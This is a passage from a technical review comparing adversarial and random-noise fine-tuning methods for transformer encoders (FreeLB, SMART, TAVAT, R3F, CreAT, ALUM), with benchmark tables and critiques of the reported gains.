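High similarity also does not guarantee that two texts have the same meaning. BAE, one of the attacks that Hauser and colleagues examined, accepts a substitution only if a separate encoder's embeddings of the original and altered sentences have a cosine similarity of at least 0.936. People gave its substitutions the lowest ratings, an average of 1.85 out of 7 in context.

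In *SenTest*, Chavan, Patankar and colleagues (2023) tested two transformers trained to represent a whole sentence as one vector. Shuffling the words barely changed the cosine similarity, but further experiments showed that the vectors contained information about word order that cosine similarity did not capture.

The effect of a displacement also depends on how the next layer transforms it. Ramanaik and colleagues examined an attack on vision-language models that aims only to lower similarity. At some feed-forward layers, the attacked hidden states had also shifted towards directions that the layer's weights shrink, but there was no such trend in the attention layers. Two displacements with the same cosine similarity can therefore differ in how much of the signal remains after the next layer.

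### Correlation with later accuracy

Wu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves a model because the model has to keep its representation stable. In these measurements, ordinary attacks changed the encoder's representation most on SST-2 and MNLI, the two tasks on which training against these attacks helped most. Four tasks form six possible pairs, so a match like this would occur by chance one time in six. SST-2 and MNLI also differ from the other two tasks in difficulty and text length, and they use fixed labels instead of a choice among candidate answers. Any of these differences could affect both how much the representation changes and how much training helps. All four measurements come from BERT, so they don't show whether the same pattern would hold for another encoder.

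Two of their results complicate the explanation. Ordinary adversarial training still raised accuracy slightly on DREAM, even though the attack there changed the encoder's representations hardly more than noise did. Training against an attack on the representation alone lowered accuracy on MNLI.

Directly changing the stability of hidden states gives better evidence of cause. Hua and colleagues penalized the distance between clean and noisy hidden states at every layer above the point where they added noise. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy over 25 runs was 70.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, 70.6% with noise alone and 73.3% with noise and the penalty. This supports a link between stable hidden states and accuracy, at least on small datasets. But the noise was random, so the result is no evidence that adversarial perturbations are needed.

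## Fine-tuning experiments: adversarial examples against random noise

Hua and colleagues raised accuracy with random noise and a penalty on unstable hidden states, without computing an attack. Computing an attack takes at least one extra backward pass per batch, which random noise avoids. That extra computation is wasted if both methods produce equally accurate models.

### The gains first reported

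In 2019 Zhu and colleagues reported that FreeLB raised the GLUE test score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large ensembles from 88.5 to 88.8. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 84.1% to 84.8% on the easy part and from 64.4% to 65.4% on the hard part. On CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test, the size of the gain depends on the baseline. FreeLB reached 78.8% on the development set, compared with 77.6% for the team's own run of ordinary fine-tuning and 78.4% in an earlier report by RoBERTa's developers, who also used no adversarial perturbations.

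SMART and TAVAT later produced larger gains on the smaller BERT. The scores below are for GLUE's development sets, and the FreeLB row comes from a rerun by Li and Qiu. CoLA tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, and its score is a correlation multiplied by 100. The other columns show accuracy.

| Training method | MNLI | CoLA | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5 | 54.7 | 84.1 | 63.5 |
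| FreeLB | 85.3 | 58.9 | 86.0 | 70.0 |
| SMART | 85.6 | 59.1 | 87.7 | 71.2 |
| TAVAT | 85.7 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 74.0 |

The gains are largest on the smallest datasets, such as RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples compared with MNLI's 393,000. Small datasets also tend to have small development sets, and some of the gains shrink or vanish on the test sets. TAVAT gained 10.5 points on RTE's development set but 4.6 on its test set. On MRPC, it gained 3.9 points on the development set, but test accuracy fell from 84.8% to 84.5%. FreeLB's test accuracy on MRPC was 83.5%.

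A weak baseline may explain part of this. Li and Qiu's twelve baseline figures for these development sets are identical to those Jiang and colleagues had published for SMART, so both groups probably measured their gains against the same runs. Those runs scored 63.5 on RTE, 2.9 points below the original BERT's score on the test set.

TAVAT's headline result also needs correcting. Li and Qiu's abstract reports a rise in the GLUE score from 78.3 to 80.9, but the first figure averages nine tasks and the second averages eight. On the same eight tasks, ordinary fine-tuning scores 79.3, FreeLB 80.5 and TAVAT 80.9, so FreeLB already achieves 1.2 points of TAVAT's 1.6-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning.

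### How much of the gain needs an attack

SMART combines an attack with a proximal term that limits how much each update changes the model's predictions. Jiang and colleagues removed each part in turn.

| Parts of SMART in use | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 84.5 | 63.5 |
| Proximal term only | 84.8 | 70.8 |
| Attack only | 85.4 | 71.2 |
| Both | 85.6 | 71.2 |

On RTE, either part alone gives nearly the whole gain. The development set has 277 examples, so the difference between 70.8 and 71.2 is about one example. A model with 110 million parameters can easily overfit 2,500 training examples, and several ways of regularizing it seem to work about equally well. On MNLI, the attack contributes most of the improvement.

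An experiment by Li and Qiu supports the same conclusion. TAVAT stores a perturbation for each vocabulary entry. After training, they added these vectors to BERT's original embeddings and fine-tuned a fresh model without adversarial training. It scored 72.0 on RTE, compared with 74.0 for full TAVAT. With vectors learned on CoLA, a quite different task, the score was still 70.0. Li and Qiu conclude that the vectors contain some information useful across tasks. But they didn't try adding random vectors of the same size, which might also have helped. When Yuan and colleagues tested NoisyTune, which adds random noise to a model's weights once before fine-tuning, it raised the larger BERT's RTE accuracy from 72.2% to 73.9%.

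### Random noise with a penalty

R3F is the most direct challenge to adversarial fine-tuning. It keeps SMART's penalty on changes in the prediction but replaces the attack with a random draw, and it has no proximal term. Aghajanyan and colleagues put its cost at 4 forward-pass units per update, compared with 3 + 3S for SMART or FreeLB with S gradient steps. That is 6 units for one step. (Counting the backward pass through the noisy run as well would give 6 units for R3F and 9 for one-step SMART, which is the same ratio.)

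The table shows development scores for RoBERTa-large on four GLUE tasks. QQP asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.

| Training method | MNLI | QQP | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.2 | 92.2 | 68.0 | 96.4 |
| FreeLB | 90.6 | 92.6 | 71.1 | 96.8 |
| SMART | 91.1 | 92.4 | 70.6 | 96.9 |
| R3F | 91.1 | 92.4 | 71.2 | 97.0 |

R3F matches or beats SMART on all four tasks and beats FreeLB on three. The comparison with FreeLB favors R3F, because R3F's scores are the best of ten runs and FreeLB's are the medians of five. FreeLB's CoLA scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 across runs. With that much variation, the best of ten runs would typically be about 1.4 points above the average, so R3F's lead of 0.1 on CoLA is not evidence that it works better than FreeLB.

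Scores on MNLI vary much less, and R3F's median over ten runs there was also 91.1. But Aghajanyan and colleagues also tested ordinary fine-tuning with longer training and a corrected version of the optimizer. Its median was 90.8, compared with 90.6 for FreeLB, so better ordinary training helped at least as much on MNLI as FreeLB's attack did.

It is also unclear how much of R3F's benefit comes from its noise. The noise has a scale of only 0.00001 per entry, and Aghajanyan and colleagues trained with dropout. If dropout switched off different units in the clean and noisy passes, it probably caused most of the difference that the penalty measures. R-Drop, a related method, adds no noise and penalizes the difference between two passes with different dropout. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on the larger BERT, R-Drop averaged 80.6 on four small GLUE tasks and R3F averaged 80.5. The same doubt applies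 to SMART, because its adversarial perturbations are similarly small.

R3F needs little compute, so Aghajanyan and colleagues could try it on summarization, where it beat ordinary fine-tuning on all three datasets. They didn't test adversarial training on those datasets, so the results don't show how R3F compares with it.

### Noise at every layer

HyPe adds random noise to the input of every transformer layer, without using an attack or a penalty. Yuan and colleagues report that it raised the larger BERT's average on the same four small tasks from 79.2 to 80.8, slightly above R3F and R-Drop. On four large tasks with RoBERTa-large, the average rose by only 0.2 points, and accuracy on MNLI fell from 90.6% to 90.3%.

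Some of HyPe's most striking gains come from avoiding failed runs. On XLNet, HyPe raised the average over the four small tasks from 72.6 to 83.0. Ordinary fine-tuning of XLNet scored 30.9 on CoLA, with a standard deviation of 25 over three runs, so at least one run must have failed. HyPe scored 64.4 with a standard deviation of 0.7. Avoiding failed runs is useful in practice, but these results are weak evidence about whether noise improves a run that would have succeeded anyway.

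Dropout also complicates the BERT result. HyPe trains without dropout on the hidden states, and its average fell from 80.8 to 79.9 when dropout was switched back on. About half the gain therefore depends on removing dropout. The comparison lacks a run with both noise and dropout switched off, which would show how much the noise contributes.

The size of the noise hardly mattered. Yuan and colleagues tried four noise levels spanning a factor of 1,000. Using any one level for all four tasks gives an average between 80.0 and 80.5 (the reported 80.8 uses the best level for each task). Such small differences would make sense if much of the gain came from removing dropout.

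Khan, Razzak and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Approach to Train Diverse Types of Language Models*, added far larger noise, with a standard deviation of 1, at a single layer. The task was to distinguish tweets that report an illness from those that use a disease word in another way, such as "I nearly had a stroke". Training on clean and noisy copies together raised the larger BERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 91.8 to 92.9. For BERT, noise worked best at the first layer and worst in the middle layers. Khan and colleagues call this adversarial training although they don't optimize the noise, so results published under that name may be evidence for random noise.

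### Seven tasks with one model

Most of the experiments so far used GLUE. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT on two GLUE tasks and five others:

- WNUT: find the names of people, places and other entities in social media posts.
- DREAM and HellaSwag, as described earlier.
- AlphaNLI: choose the more plausible explanation of what happened between two events.
- RACE: answer questions from English reading exams.

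Each score is an average over five runs, and the last column averages the five tasks outside GLUE.

| Training method | MNLI | QQP | RACE | AlphaNLI | HellaSwag | DREAM | WNUT | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.3 | 71.6 | 65.3 | 65.2 | 39.4 | 63.0 | 48.6 | 56.3 |
| FreeLB | 85.5 | 73.1 | 62.8 | 65.3 | 39.8 | 64.1 | 48.2 | 56.0 |
| SMART | 85.6 | 72.7 | 63.3 | 65.1 | 39.2 | 64.5 | 48.8 | 56.2 |
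| Ordinary attack | 85.2 | 72.9 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 36.0 | 63.8 | 49.7 | 55.5 |
| CreAT | 85.3 | 73.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 40.5 | 66.0 | 49.9 | 58.3 |

Wu and colleagues appear to report an average of 56.4 for FreeLB, 0.1 above ordinary fine-tuning, but the five scores average 56.0, which is 0.3 below it.

Every method gained about a point on MNLI and QQP, and CreAT did no better there than the others. Outside GLUE, only CreAT improved the average. On DREAM, it beat the ordinary attack by 2.2 points, much more than the variation between runs. On RACE, the three older methods all lost at least 2 points, while CreAT gained 2.7.

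The older methods helped on some of the hard tasks. All three improved results on DREAM, and the ordinary attack gained 1.1 points on WNUT. The ordinary attack's low average comes mainly from losses of 3.4 points on HellaSwag and 2.3 on RACE.

Li and Qiu also found that FreeLB can hurt performance when a model labels individual words. On CoNLL-2003, where the task is to find names in news text, FreeLB lowered BERT's F1 score from 95.2 to 94.9, while TAVAT raised it to 95.4. FreeLB helped slightly on a larger collection with 18 types of name.

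### Step size as a rival explanation

Wu and colleagues also report that FreeLB scored 36.6 on HellaSwag with a step size of 0.1 and 39.8 with 0.001. This 3.2-point difference is almost as large as the number of points the ordinary attack lost on this task. The table uses FreeLB's better score.

Wu and colleagues do not report which step size produced the ordinary attack's 36.0 on HellaSwag. If it was 0.1, a smaller step might have avoided most of the drop in score. If the attack had matched ordinary fine-tuning on HellaSwag, its five-task average would have been 56.2 instead of 55.5. Wu and colleagues searched over three step sizes, so 36.0 may be the best the attack could do, but its closeness to FreeLB's worse score is suspicious.

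The smaller step also makes FreeLB much less adversarial. With a bound of 0.1, FreeLB usually starts from a random perturbation of length about 0.058. Wu and colleagues allowed one or two steps, so a step size of 0.001 moves the perturbation by at most 0.002. If they kept the usual start, the version of FreeLB that scored 39.8 was trained on perturbations close to random noise. On HellaSwag, weakening the attack removed the harm, but the score was only 0.4 points above ordinary fine-tuning.

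CreAT worked well on every dataset with a step size of 0.1. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that its attack finds a better direction. Being easier to tune is an advantage whatever the cause. But CreAT has a setting that the ordinary attack lacks, the weight τ on the similarity term, and any search over τ would give CreAT extra chances to find a good model. The paper doesn't report whether τ varied between tasks.

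FreeLB is also sensitive to dropout. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with RoBERTa-large, ordinary fine-tuning scored a median of 67.6 on CoLA. FreeLB scored 69.3 when the dropout mask changed between attack steps and 71.1 when it stayed fixed. Fixing the mask lets successive steps attack the same network, so the higher score could be evidence that a better-optimized attack trains a better model. But fixing the mask also changes the gradients that FreeLB averages for the weight update, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

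### Noise, task loss and similarity compared

Wu and colleagues also trained the smaller BERT with four kinds of perturbation and the same training loss. This comparison bears most directly on their theory. Each score is an average over three runs.

| Perturbation | MNLI | DREAM | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| Random noise | 84.1 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Attack on the task loss | 85.2 | 64.0 | 64.9 |
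| Attack on similarity | 83.5 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| Both (CreAT) | 85.3 | 66.4 | 67.1 |

The MNLI results are some of the best evidence that optimizing the perturbation matters. Random noise did not help, while the ordinary attack gained 0.9 points over no perturbation. The ordinary attack beat noise by only 0.4 points on DREAM and tied with it on AlphaNLI, although the paper's text describes it as superior to noise on all three tasks.

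This doesn't contradict R3F. The noise here enters only through the task loss, whereas R3F also penalizes any change in the prediction. HyPe, which has no such penalty, didn't help on MNLI either. Noise may be enough if the training loss explicitly penalizes changes in the prediction, and an attack may be necessary otherwise.

The results for the similarity attack are harder to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' theory. They call examples that move the representation "the necessary driver" of adversarial training's success. An attack on similarity alone is designed only to move the representation, yet it left MNLI accuracy 0.8 points below ordinary fine-tuning and 0.6 below random noise. Moving the representation is therefore not enough to improve accuracy. CreAT moved it further than the ordinary attack did, as measured by similarity, but scored only 0.1 points higher on this task.

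The results are consistent with a weaker version of the theory. On DREAM and AlphaNLI, where the ordinary task-loss attack offered little or nothing beyond noise, the similarity attack helped and the combination helped most. On AlphaNLI, the task-loss attack alone lowered the score by 0.3 points and the similarity attack alone raised it by 0.5, but together they raised it by 1.9. Moving the representation may be useful mainly when the attack also raises the task loss. A perturbation that only lowers similarity might use its limited length on changes unrelated to the task, or might erase distinctions the task depends on. These experiments provide no direct evidence for either possibility.

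On MNLI, accuracy fell when Wu and colleagues removed the part of the attack that raises the training loss and recovered when they restored it. This suggests that the benefit of adversarial training on MNLI comes from raising the loss. Wu and colleagues, however, infer from the drop that the benefit sometimes does not come from raising the loss.

Zhu and colleagues had proposed, as a related explanation for FreeLB, that models whose loss changes less under perturbation generalize better. To measure stability, they attacked fine-tuned RoBERTa models with 2,000 gradient steps and recorded how far the loss rose. On RTE the FreeLB model was both the most stable and the most accurate, but on two other tasks a less stable model scored higher. On MRPC the FreeLB model's loss rose about a third as much as the ordinary model's, but the ordinary model was more accurate, at 91.7% against 91.2%. On CoLA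 the loss of a model trained with PGD rose about 20 times as much as the ordinary model's, but the PGD model scored 70.8 against 69.9.

### Reruns by other teams

A method's inventors have reason to tune it carefully, so tests by other teams are a useful check. In *Virtual Data Augmentation*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested FreeLB and the attack from SMART on the smaller BERT, using the original papers' recommended settings. They left out SMART's proximal term because they lacked the computing resources. The table shows accuracy on the unaltered test texts. Yelp, IMDB and MR consist of reviews. The task in AG's News is to sort news by topic, and the task in QNLI is to decide whether a passage answers a question.

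| Training method | Yelp | IMDB | AG's News | MR | MRPC | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7 | 93.8 | 94.4 | 86.8 | 82.6 | 90.9 |
| FreeLB | 96.0 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 87.9 | 82.7 | 91.0 |
| SMART, attack only | 96.0 | 94.0 | 94.4 | 88.0 | 83.1 | 90.9 |
| Virtual data augmentation | 95.9 | 93.8 | 94.6 | 87.8 | 83.1 | 91.3 |

The two attacks raised accuracy by just over a point on MR and changed it by between −0.2 and +0.5 points elsewhere. On MRPC, SMART's attack gained 0.5 points here, while Jiang and colleagues reported a gain of 3.6 points for full SMART on the development set.

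The last row shows Zhou and colleagues' own method, which replaces each token's embedding with a weighted mixture of embeddings from the vocabulary. The weights depend on a language model's estimate of how well each word would fit in that position, and they are varied with random noise instead of a gradient attack. As in R3F, training penalizes any change in the prediction. The method's average gain over the six datasets was about 0.4 points, the same as SMART's attack and slightly more than FreeLB's 0.25. With one set of results per method and no reported spread between runs, we can't tell from such small differences which method is best.

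The later comparisons described above fit these findings. Chen, Lv and Su found that no method consistently did best on biomedical text, and the developers of HABIB_TAZ replaced FreeLB with a simpler penalty that had scored the same.

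## Tests that keep the encoder and replace the head

Adversarial training can strengthen the encoder or only adjust the head, and researchers can't tell which happened from the scores of a model that keeps both. If an advantage remains after they replace the head, it must come from the encoder.

This test has two versions. In the first, researchers pre-train the model adversarially, discard the word-guessing head and fine-tune the whole model on an ordinary task. In the second, they fine-tune the model adversarially on one task, freeze the encoder and train a small new classifier (a probe) on another. Freezing the encoder gives a cleaner comparison, because fine-tuning also changes the encoder and can erase what it learned in the earlier training.

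### ALUM: attacks during pre-training

*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) was the first broad study of adversarial pre-training for transformers. Its method, ALUM, uses the same kind of attack and penalty as SMART but leaves out the proximal term.

They preferred this virtual objective to the task loss because the labels in pre-training are unreliable. If the hidden word in "a smile on your face" is "smile", then "scar" counts as an error, although "a scar on your face" is also good English. An attack on the task loss pushes the model away from the one word that happened to be in the text. Pre-training also benefited from a heavier penalty, so they weighted it ten times as heavily as in fine-tuning.

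The smaller BERT was pre-trained on Wikipedia for a million steps, with the adversarial penalty added for the second half. An adversarial step needs two more forward passes and one more backward pass than an ordinary step. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the whole run takes about as long as 1.67 million ordinary steps. The control was a BERT trained for 1.6 million ordinary steps, so the training times were about equal. All the models then received new heads and ordinary fine-tuning.

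| Pre-training | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 | HellaSwag | ANLI | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 84.5 | 76.5 | 39.5 | 47.4 | 54.0 |
| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 85.0 | 77.8 | 40.3 | 47.8 | 56.2 |
| ALUM, 1 million steps | 85.8 | 80.2 | 44.0 | 50.1 | 60.4 |

(SQuAD asks questions about a paragraph, and the adversarial version adds misleading sentences. Both SQuAD columns show F1 scores and the others show accuracy. The Adversarial SQuAD column is for AddSent, one of its two test sets.)

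ALUM beat the time-matched control on every task, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. Its attack depends only on the model's output and reaches the encoder through a head that is discarded at fine-tuning. The encoder still improved, so an attack based on the output can do more than train the head. This may be easier with the large word-guessing head than with a classifier that has few labels.

The experiment lacks a version with random noise. As with R3F, the perturbations are so small that dropout could account for much of the change the penalty measures, if Liu and colleagues kept BERT's usual dropout.

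"Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models" also reports results from continuing the pre-training of RoBERTa-large for 100,000 steps. Without adversarial perturbations, the extra training changed accuracy on MNLI from 90.2% to 90.3% and on SST-2 from 96.4% to 96.3%. With ALUM, the scores were 90.9% and 96.6%. The reported gain on ANLI is much larger, from 49.7% to 57.0%, but the first figure comes from ANLI's creators and there is no control with ordinary continued training. On the development set, accuracy in ANLI's first round fell from 73.8% to 73.3%, and the improvement came from the other two rounds.

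Adversarial fine-tuning still helped after adversarial pre-training. When Liu and colleagues used SMART to fine-tune the RoBERTa model that ALUM had pre-trained, its accuracy on ANLI's development set rose by another 1.1 points.

### CreAT at an equal number of steps

Wu and colleagues took the pretrained smaller BERT and DeBERTa-large and continued training them to predict masked words. They trained for 100,000 steps, with 512 texts per step, on nearly 100 gigabytes of web pages. They then removed the word-prediction head and fine-tuned the models without adversarial perturbations.

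The BERT experiment compares four kinds of continued pre-training, each with the same number of steps. Two of the three test tasks come from PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words, often in a different order. The model must decide whether the two sentences in a pair mean the same thing. For example, "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" do not. One PAWS task uses questions from Quora, and the other uses sentences from Wikipedia.

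| Continued pre-training | HellaSwag | PAWS-QQP | PAWS-Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.6 | 88.5 | 92.0 |
| FreeLB | 42.7 | 88.2 | 92.1 |
| Ordinary attack | 43.1 | 89.3 | 92.8 |
| CreAT | 43.8 | 90.2 | 93.1 |

CreAT did best on all three tasks, as Wu and colleagues' theory predicts. But the ordinary attack also improved on ordinary pre-training, by an average of 0.7 points compared with CreAT's 1.3, so an attack that ignores the representation achieves about half of CreAT's gain. When Wu and colleagues used the same ordinary attack in fine-tuning, it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag by 3.4 points. Its effect therefore seems to depend on the head it works through or on the training task.

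FreeLB's failure to help may be weak evidence about attacks. The paper's main text gives one ascent step for all adversarial pre-training, but a table in its appendix gives two. If FreeLB made only one pass per batch, it trained on random noise alone. Its results would then serve as the missing noise control, and the ordinary attack's lead of 0.4 to 1.1 points over FreeLB would be evidence that optimizing the perturbation matters.

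CreAT and ordinary pre-training were compared after the same number of steps, but in the time CreAT needs for 100,000 steps, ordinary pre-training could have run for about 300,000. More ordinary training does help on HellaSwag, where the first 100,000 additional steps without any attack raised the original BERT's score of 39.4 by 3.2 points. CreAT added another 1.2. CreAT and the ordinary attack can be compared at equal computation, since both need the same number of passes, and CreAT led by 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3 points. The scores are averages over five runs, but the paper doesn't report their spread, and the five runs may all have started from a single pre-trained encoder for each method.

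### Altered and adversarial text

AdvGLUE contains text altered to mislead the model under test, whereas PAWS and HellaSwag contain difficult text without such alterations. On AdvGLUE's development set, the smaller BERT averaged 35.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 37.6% with FreeLB. It averaged 36.4% after 100,000 steps of ordinary continued pre-training and 39.1% after the same number of CreAT steps.

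Wu and colleagues highlight CreAT's 8.4-point lead over ordinary continued pre-training on the main MNLI set. Much of that lead exists because ordinary continued pre-training lowered BERT's score from 32.6% to 27.6%. CreAT scored 3.4 points higher than the original BERT.

Every version of BERT scored between 31% and 36% on SST-2, which has two labels, so guessing would score about 50%. The alterations evidently mislead BERT in particular. A model can improve on a fixed test like this just by making different mistakes from the models that the alterations were designed to fool. That might explain some of the 1.0-point increase in the average from ordinary continued pre-training.

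DeBERTa-large's results on the hidden test set varied widely between tasks.

| Task in AdvGLUE | DeBERTa-large | After CreAT pre-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 57.9 | 63.5 | +5.6 |
| QQP, accuracy | 60.4 | 67.5 | +7.1 |
| QQP, F1 | 48.0 | 54.5 | +6.5 |
| QNLI | 57.9 | 61.8 | +3.9 |
| MNLI, main set | 58.4 | 56.7 | −1.7 |
| MNLI, second set | 52.5 | 51.7 | −0.8 |
| RTE | 78.9 | 72.0 | −6.9 |
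| Average | 59.1 | 61.1 | +2.0 |

All three scores that dropped are on tasks that test whether one sentence follows from another, and the drop on RTE is almost as large as the biggest gain. An encoder that had become more robust in general should not lose so much on one family of tasks. QQP, where CreAT helped most, also counts twice in the average because it has two measures. If each of the five tasks counts once, the average gain shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.6.

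CreAT also raised scores on ANLI, a test of the same kind. DeBERTa-large's average over the three rounds rose from 68.1% to 69.3%, with the largest gain, 1.9 points, in the hardest round. The smaller BERT's average rose from 47.4% to 49.7%, about level with the larger BERT's 49.6%. ALUM beat its time-matched control on ANLI by 2.3 points, the same as CreAT's gain over a BERT with no additional pre-training. This comparison is rough because the two studies fine-tuned on different combinations of datasets, but it is no evidence that attacking the representation works better here than attacking the output.

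On the AddSent version of Adversarial SQuAD, CreAT pre-training raised the smaller BERT's F1 score from 65.7 to 69.5, compared with 67.4 for fine-tuning with FreeLB. DeBERTa-large gained only 0.8 points, from 86.5 to 87.3. As with ANLI, the paper reports no control with ordinary continued pre-training for these tests, or for DeBERTa on any test, so some of the gain could come from training on another 100 gigabytes of text.

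### The leaderboards since 2022

Wu and colleagues report ranking first on AdvGLUE on March 16, 2022, and on HellaSwag on May 5, 2022. On HellaSwag, CreAT raised DeBERTa-large from 93.0% to 94.9%. People score 95.6%, so little room for improvement remained.

CreAT's AdvGLUE record lasted about four months. The leaderboard, which counts each task once, lists CreAT at 62.5 under the date March 31, 2022. An entry from CASIA, a Chinese research institute, overtook it on July 24 with 65.5 and still holds first place. The board has had no new entries since. Of the two models on the board that were fine-tuned with SMART, RoBERTa scored higher than it did without SMART (53.7 versus 50.2), but BERT scored lower (30.3 versus 33.7).

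AdvGLUE's organizers published the test set with its annotations in January 2024, so more recent models may have seen the answers in training.

Both AdvGLUE and ANLI remain in use, now largely for testing models that answer prompts. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran AdvGLUE and an extension of it, AdvGLUE++, among the 46 tests in *aiXamine*, which covered more than 120 language models. They found that training can greatly affect robustness. Two models with the same base architecture scored 56.9 and 2.6, and they attribute the lower score to distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) uses ANLI to test current models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large for reference. *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026) uses ANLI's third round to study how worked examples in a prompt affect the answers. All of this work attacks models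 through altered text, without adding a vector to the embeddings.

### Probing a frozen encoder

Fine-tuning can make an encoder lose information that would have been useful for other tasks, which Aghajanyan and colleagues call "representational collapse". For example, a model fine-tuned to sort film reviews may keep only the information it needs for that task.

"Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse" measures how much fine-tuning damages an encoder's representations by testing what a new head can still extract from them. The distance between the representations before and after fine-tuning is a poor measure of this damage. Adding the same constant to every vector changes all the distances but loses no information, since a new head can subtract the constant. The paper fine-tunes RoBERTa on SST-2, freezes the encoder, and trains a linear layer for each of six other GLUE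 tasks. On every task, either R3F or its extension R4F did best. Ordinary fine-tuning did worst, with SMART in between.

SMART's place in that ranking suggests that an output-driven attack can also help preserve an encoder, although SMART's proximal term, which limits each update, could just as well be the reason. R3F's better results suggest that the attack isn't necessary.

In a second experiment, they fine-tuned one model on SST-2, QNLI, QQP and RTE in turn, and after each stage tested how well a new linear layer could still perform SST-2. The score fell with ordinary fine-tuning but changed much less with their methods. They then repeated the sequence three times, and R4F again retained more than ordinary fine-tuning.

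R3F's advantage disappeared when another team repeated the first test on a larger scale. Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, fine-tuned the larger BERT on each of eight tasks and then trained new linear heads for twelve others. R3F averaged 38.5 across all of these, compared with 39.4 for ordinary fine-tuning, and did worse after five of the eight tasks. Fine-tuning with noise of a similar size added to the embeddings, but without R3F's penalty, averaged 41.7.

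They also measured how widely the sentence vectors spread out. If all the vectors lie close to one line, a linear head has little information to use. Their measure, an average of the spread along the five most important directions, was 397 for R3F and 396 for ordinary fine-tuning.

The two studies used different models, and SST-2, the task on which Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned, was not among the eight that Razdaibiedina and colleagues used. They were also proposing a rival method and used one learning rate for everything, which may not have suited R3F. But their test is broader. They left out SMART and FreeLB because R3F had outperformed both in earlier work, so the original experiment is the only evidence for SMART's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning.

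### What adversarial fine-tuning preserves

Ebrahimi and colleagues asked what an encoder loses in fine-tuning, and whether it loses less when fine-tuning includes attacks on the task loss. They fine-tuned BERT on four classification tasks, with and without a 20-step PGD attack. The tasks were AG's News and MR, which appeared earlier, along with DBpedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries by subject, and SUBJ, which separates opinions from factual statements.

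The first test used the encoder to predict masked words again, one at a time, and measured how far its predictions had moved from those of the original BERT. The models fine-tuned with the 20-step attack stayed closer to the original on all four tasks, although the training loss contains no term that rewards closeness to it.

The word-guessing head also allows a test of grammar. In "the girls hurt ___", a model that tracks agreement should assign a higher probability to "themselves" than to "herself". A second test uses a linear probe, trained on the last layer, for dependency parsing, which means finding the word that each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. The original BERT scored 95.3% on this kind of agreement and 79.3% on parsing.

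| Fine-tuned on | Agreement, ordinary | Agreement, adversarial | Parsing, ordinary | Parsing, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 95.1 | 93.5 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| SUBJ | 73.7 | 89.4 | 72.7 | 74.8 |
| AG's News | 65.0 | 90.7 | 69.7 | 74.0 |
| MR | 69.5 | 90.0 | 66.6 | 74.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews lowered the encoder's parsing score by 12.7 points, while adversarial fine-tuning lowered it by 5.1. The largest advantages reported in the abstract, 38% for agreement and 11% for parsing, are relative gains, equivalent to 25.7 and 7.6 percentage points.

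The agreement figures probably overstate the benefit. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose the perturbation size from four values using sentences from the same test collection, which favours the adversarial models. On a second collection, the advantage in the same kind of agreement after training on AG's News was only 3.1 points, because ordinary fine-tuning did far less damage there. The parsing results don't depend on the first collection in the same way, and the adversarial model did better in all four comparisons.

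The models differed mostly in the layers near the output. At the eighth layer, the adversarial models parsed at least a point better than the ordinary ones, and for models trained on MR the gap widened to 7.6 points by the last layer. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to a few telling words, such as "stunning" in a film review, which come to dominate every other word's vector in ordinary fine-tuning. An attack makes it risky to depend on so few words. To support this explanation, they replaced all the vectors in one layer with a much simpler approximation, built from only one or two patterns across the sentence. The adversarial models lost more accuracy than the ordinary ones, which suggests that their word vectors had remained more varied.

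That result also shows that "robust" has a narrow meaning here. The adversarial models were trained to withstand small changes to the embeddings, but they were more sensitive than the ordinary models to this large change in their hidden states. They were also more sensitive to word order, which is desirable in a model that is supposed to use grammar. On SUBJ, shuffling the words lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 81.2% for the ordinary model and from 96.5% to 72.6% for the adversarial one.

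All of these attacks targeted the task loss of a classifier with few labels, where an output-driven attack should affect the encoder least. They still clearly changed the encoder. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that ordinary attacks moved the encoder on SST-2, a task much like MR. A stricter test of their theory would repeat the parsing probe after adversarial fine-tuning on HellaSwag, where the ordinary attack moved the encoder no more than noise did. It would also include models trained with random noise, which Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test.

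### Drift and sensitivity

R3F aims to stop representations from moving, while CreAT deliberately moves them as far as it can. Both claim to produce better encoders. The apparent conflict comes from using one word for two different movements. Write h(x; θ) for the representation of an input x by an encoder with weights θ, and let θ₀ be the weights before fine-tuning. Then

drift = ‖ h(x; θ) − h(x; θ₀) ‖

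sensitivity = ‖ h(x + δ; θ) − h(x; θ) ‖

Drift compares two sets of weights on the same input. Sensitivity compares two inputs under the same weights.

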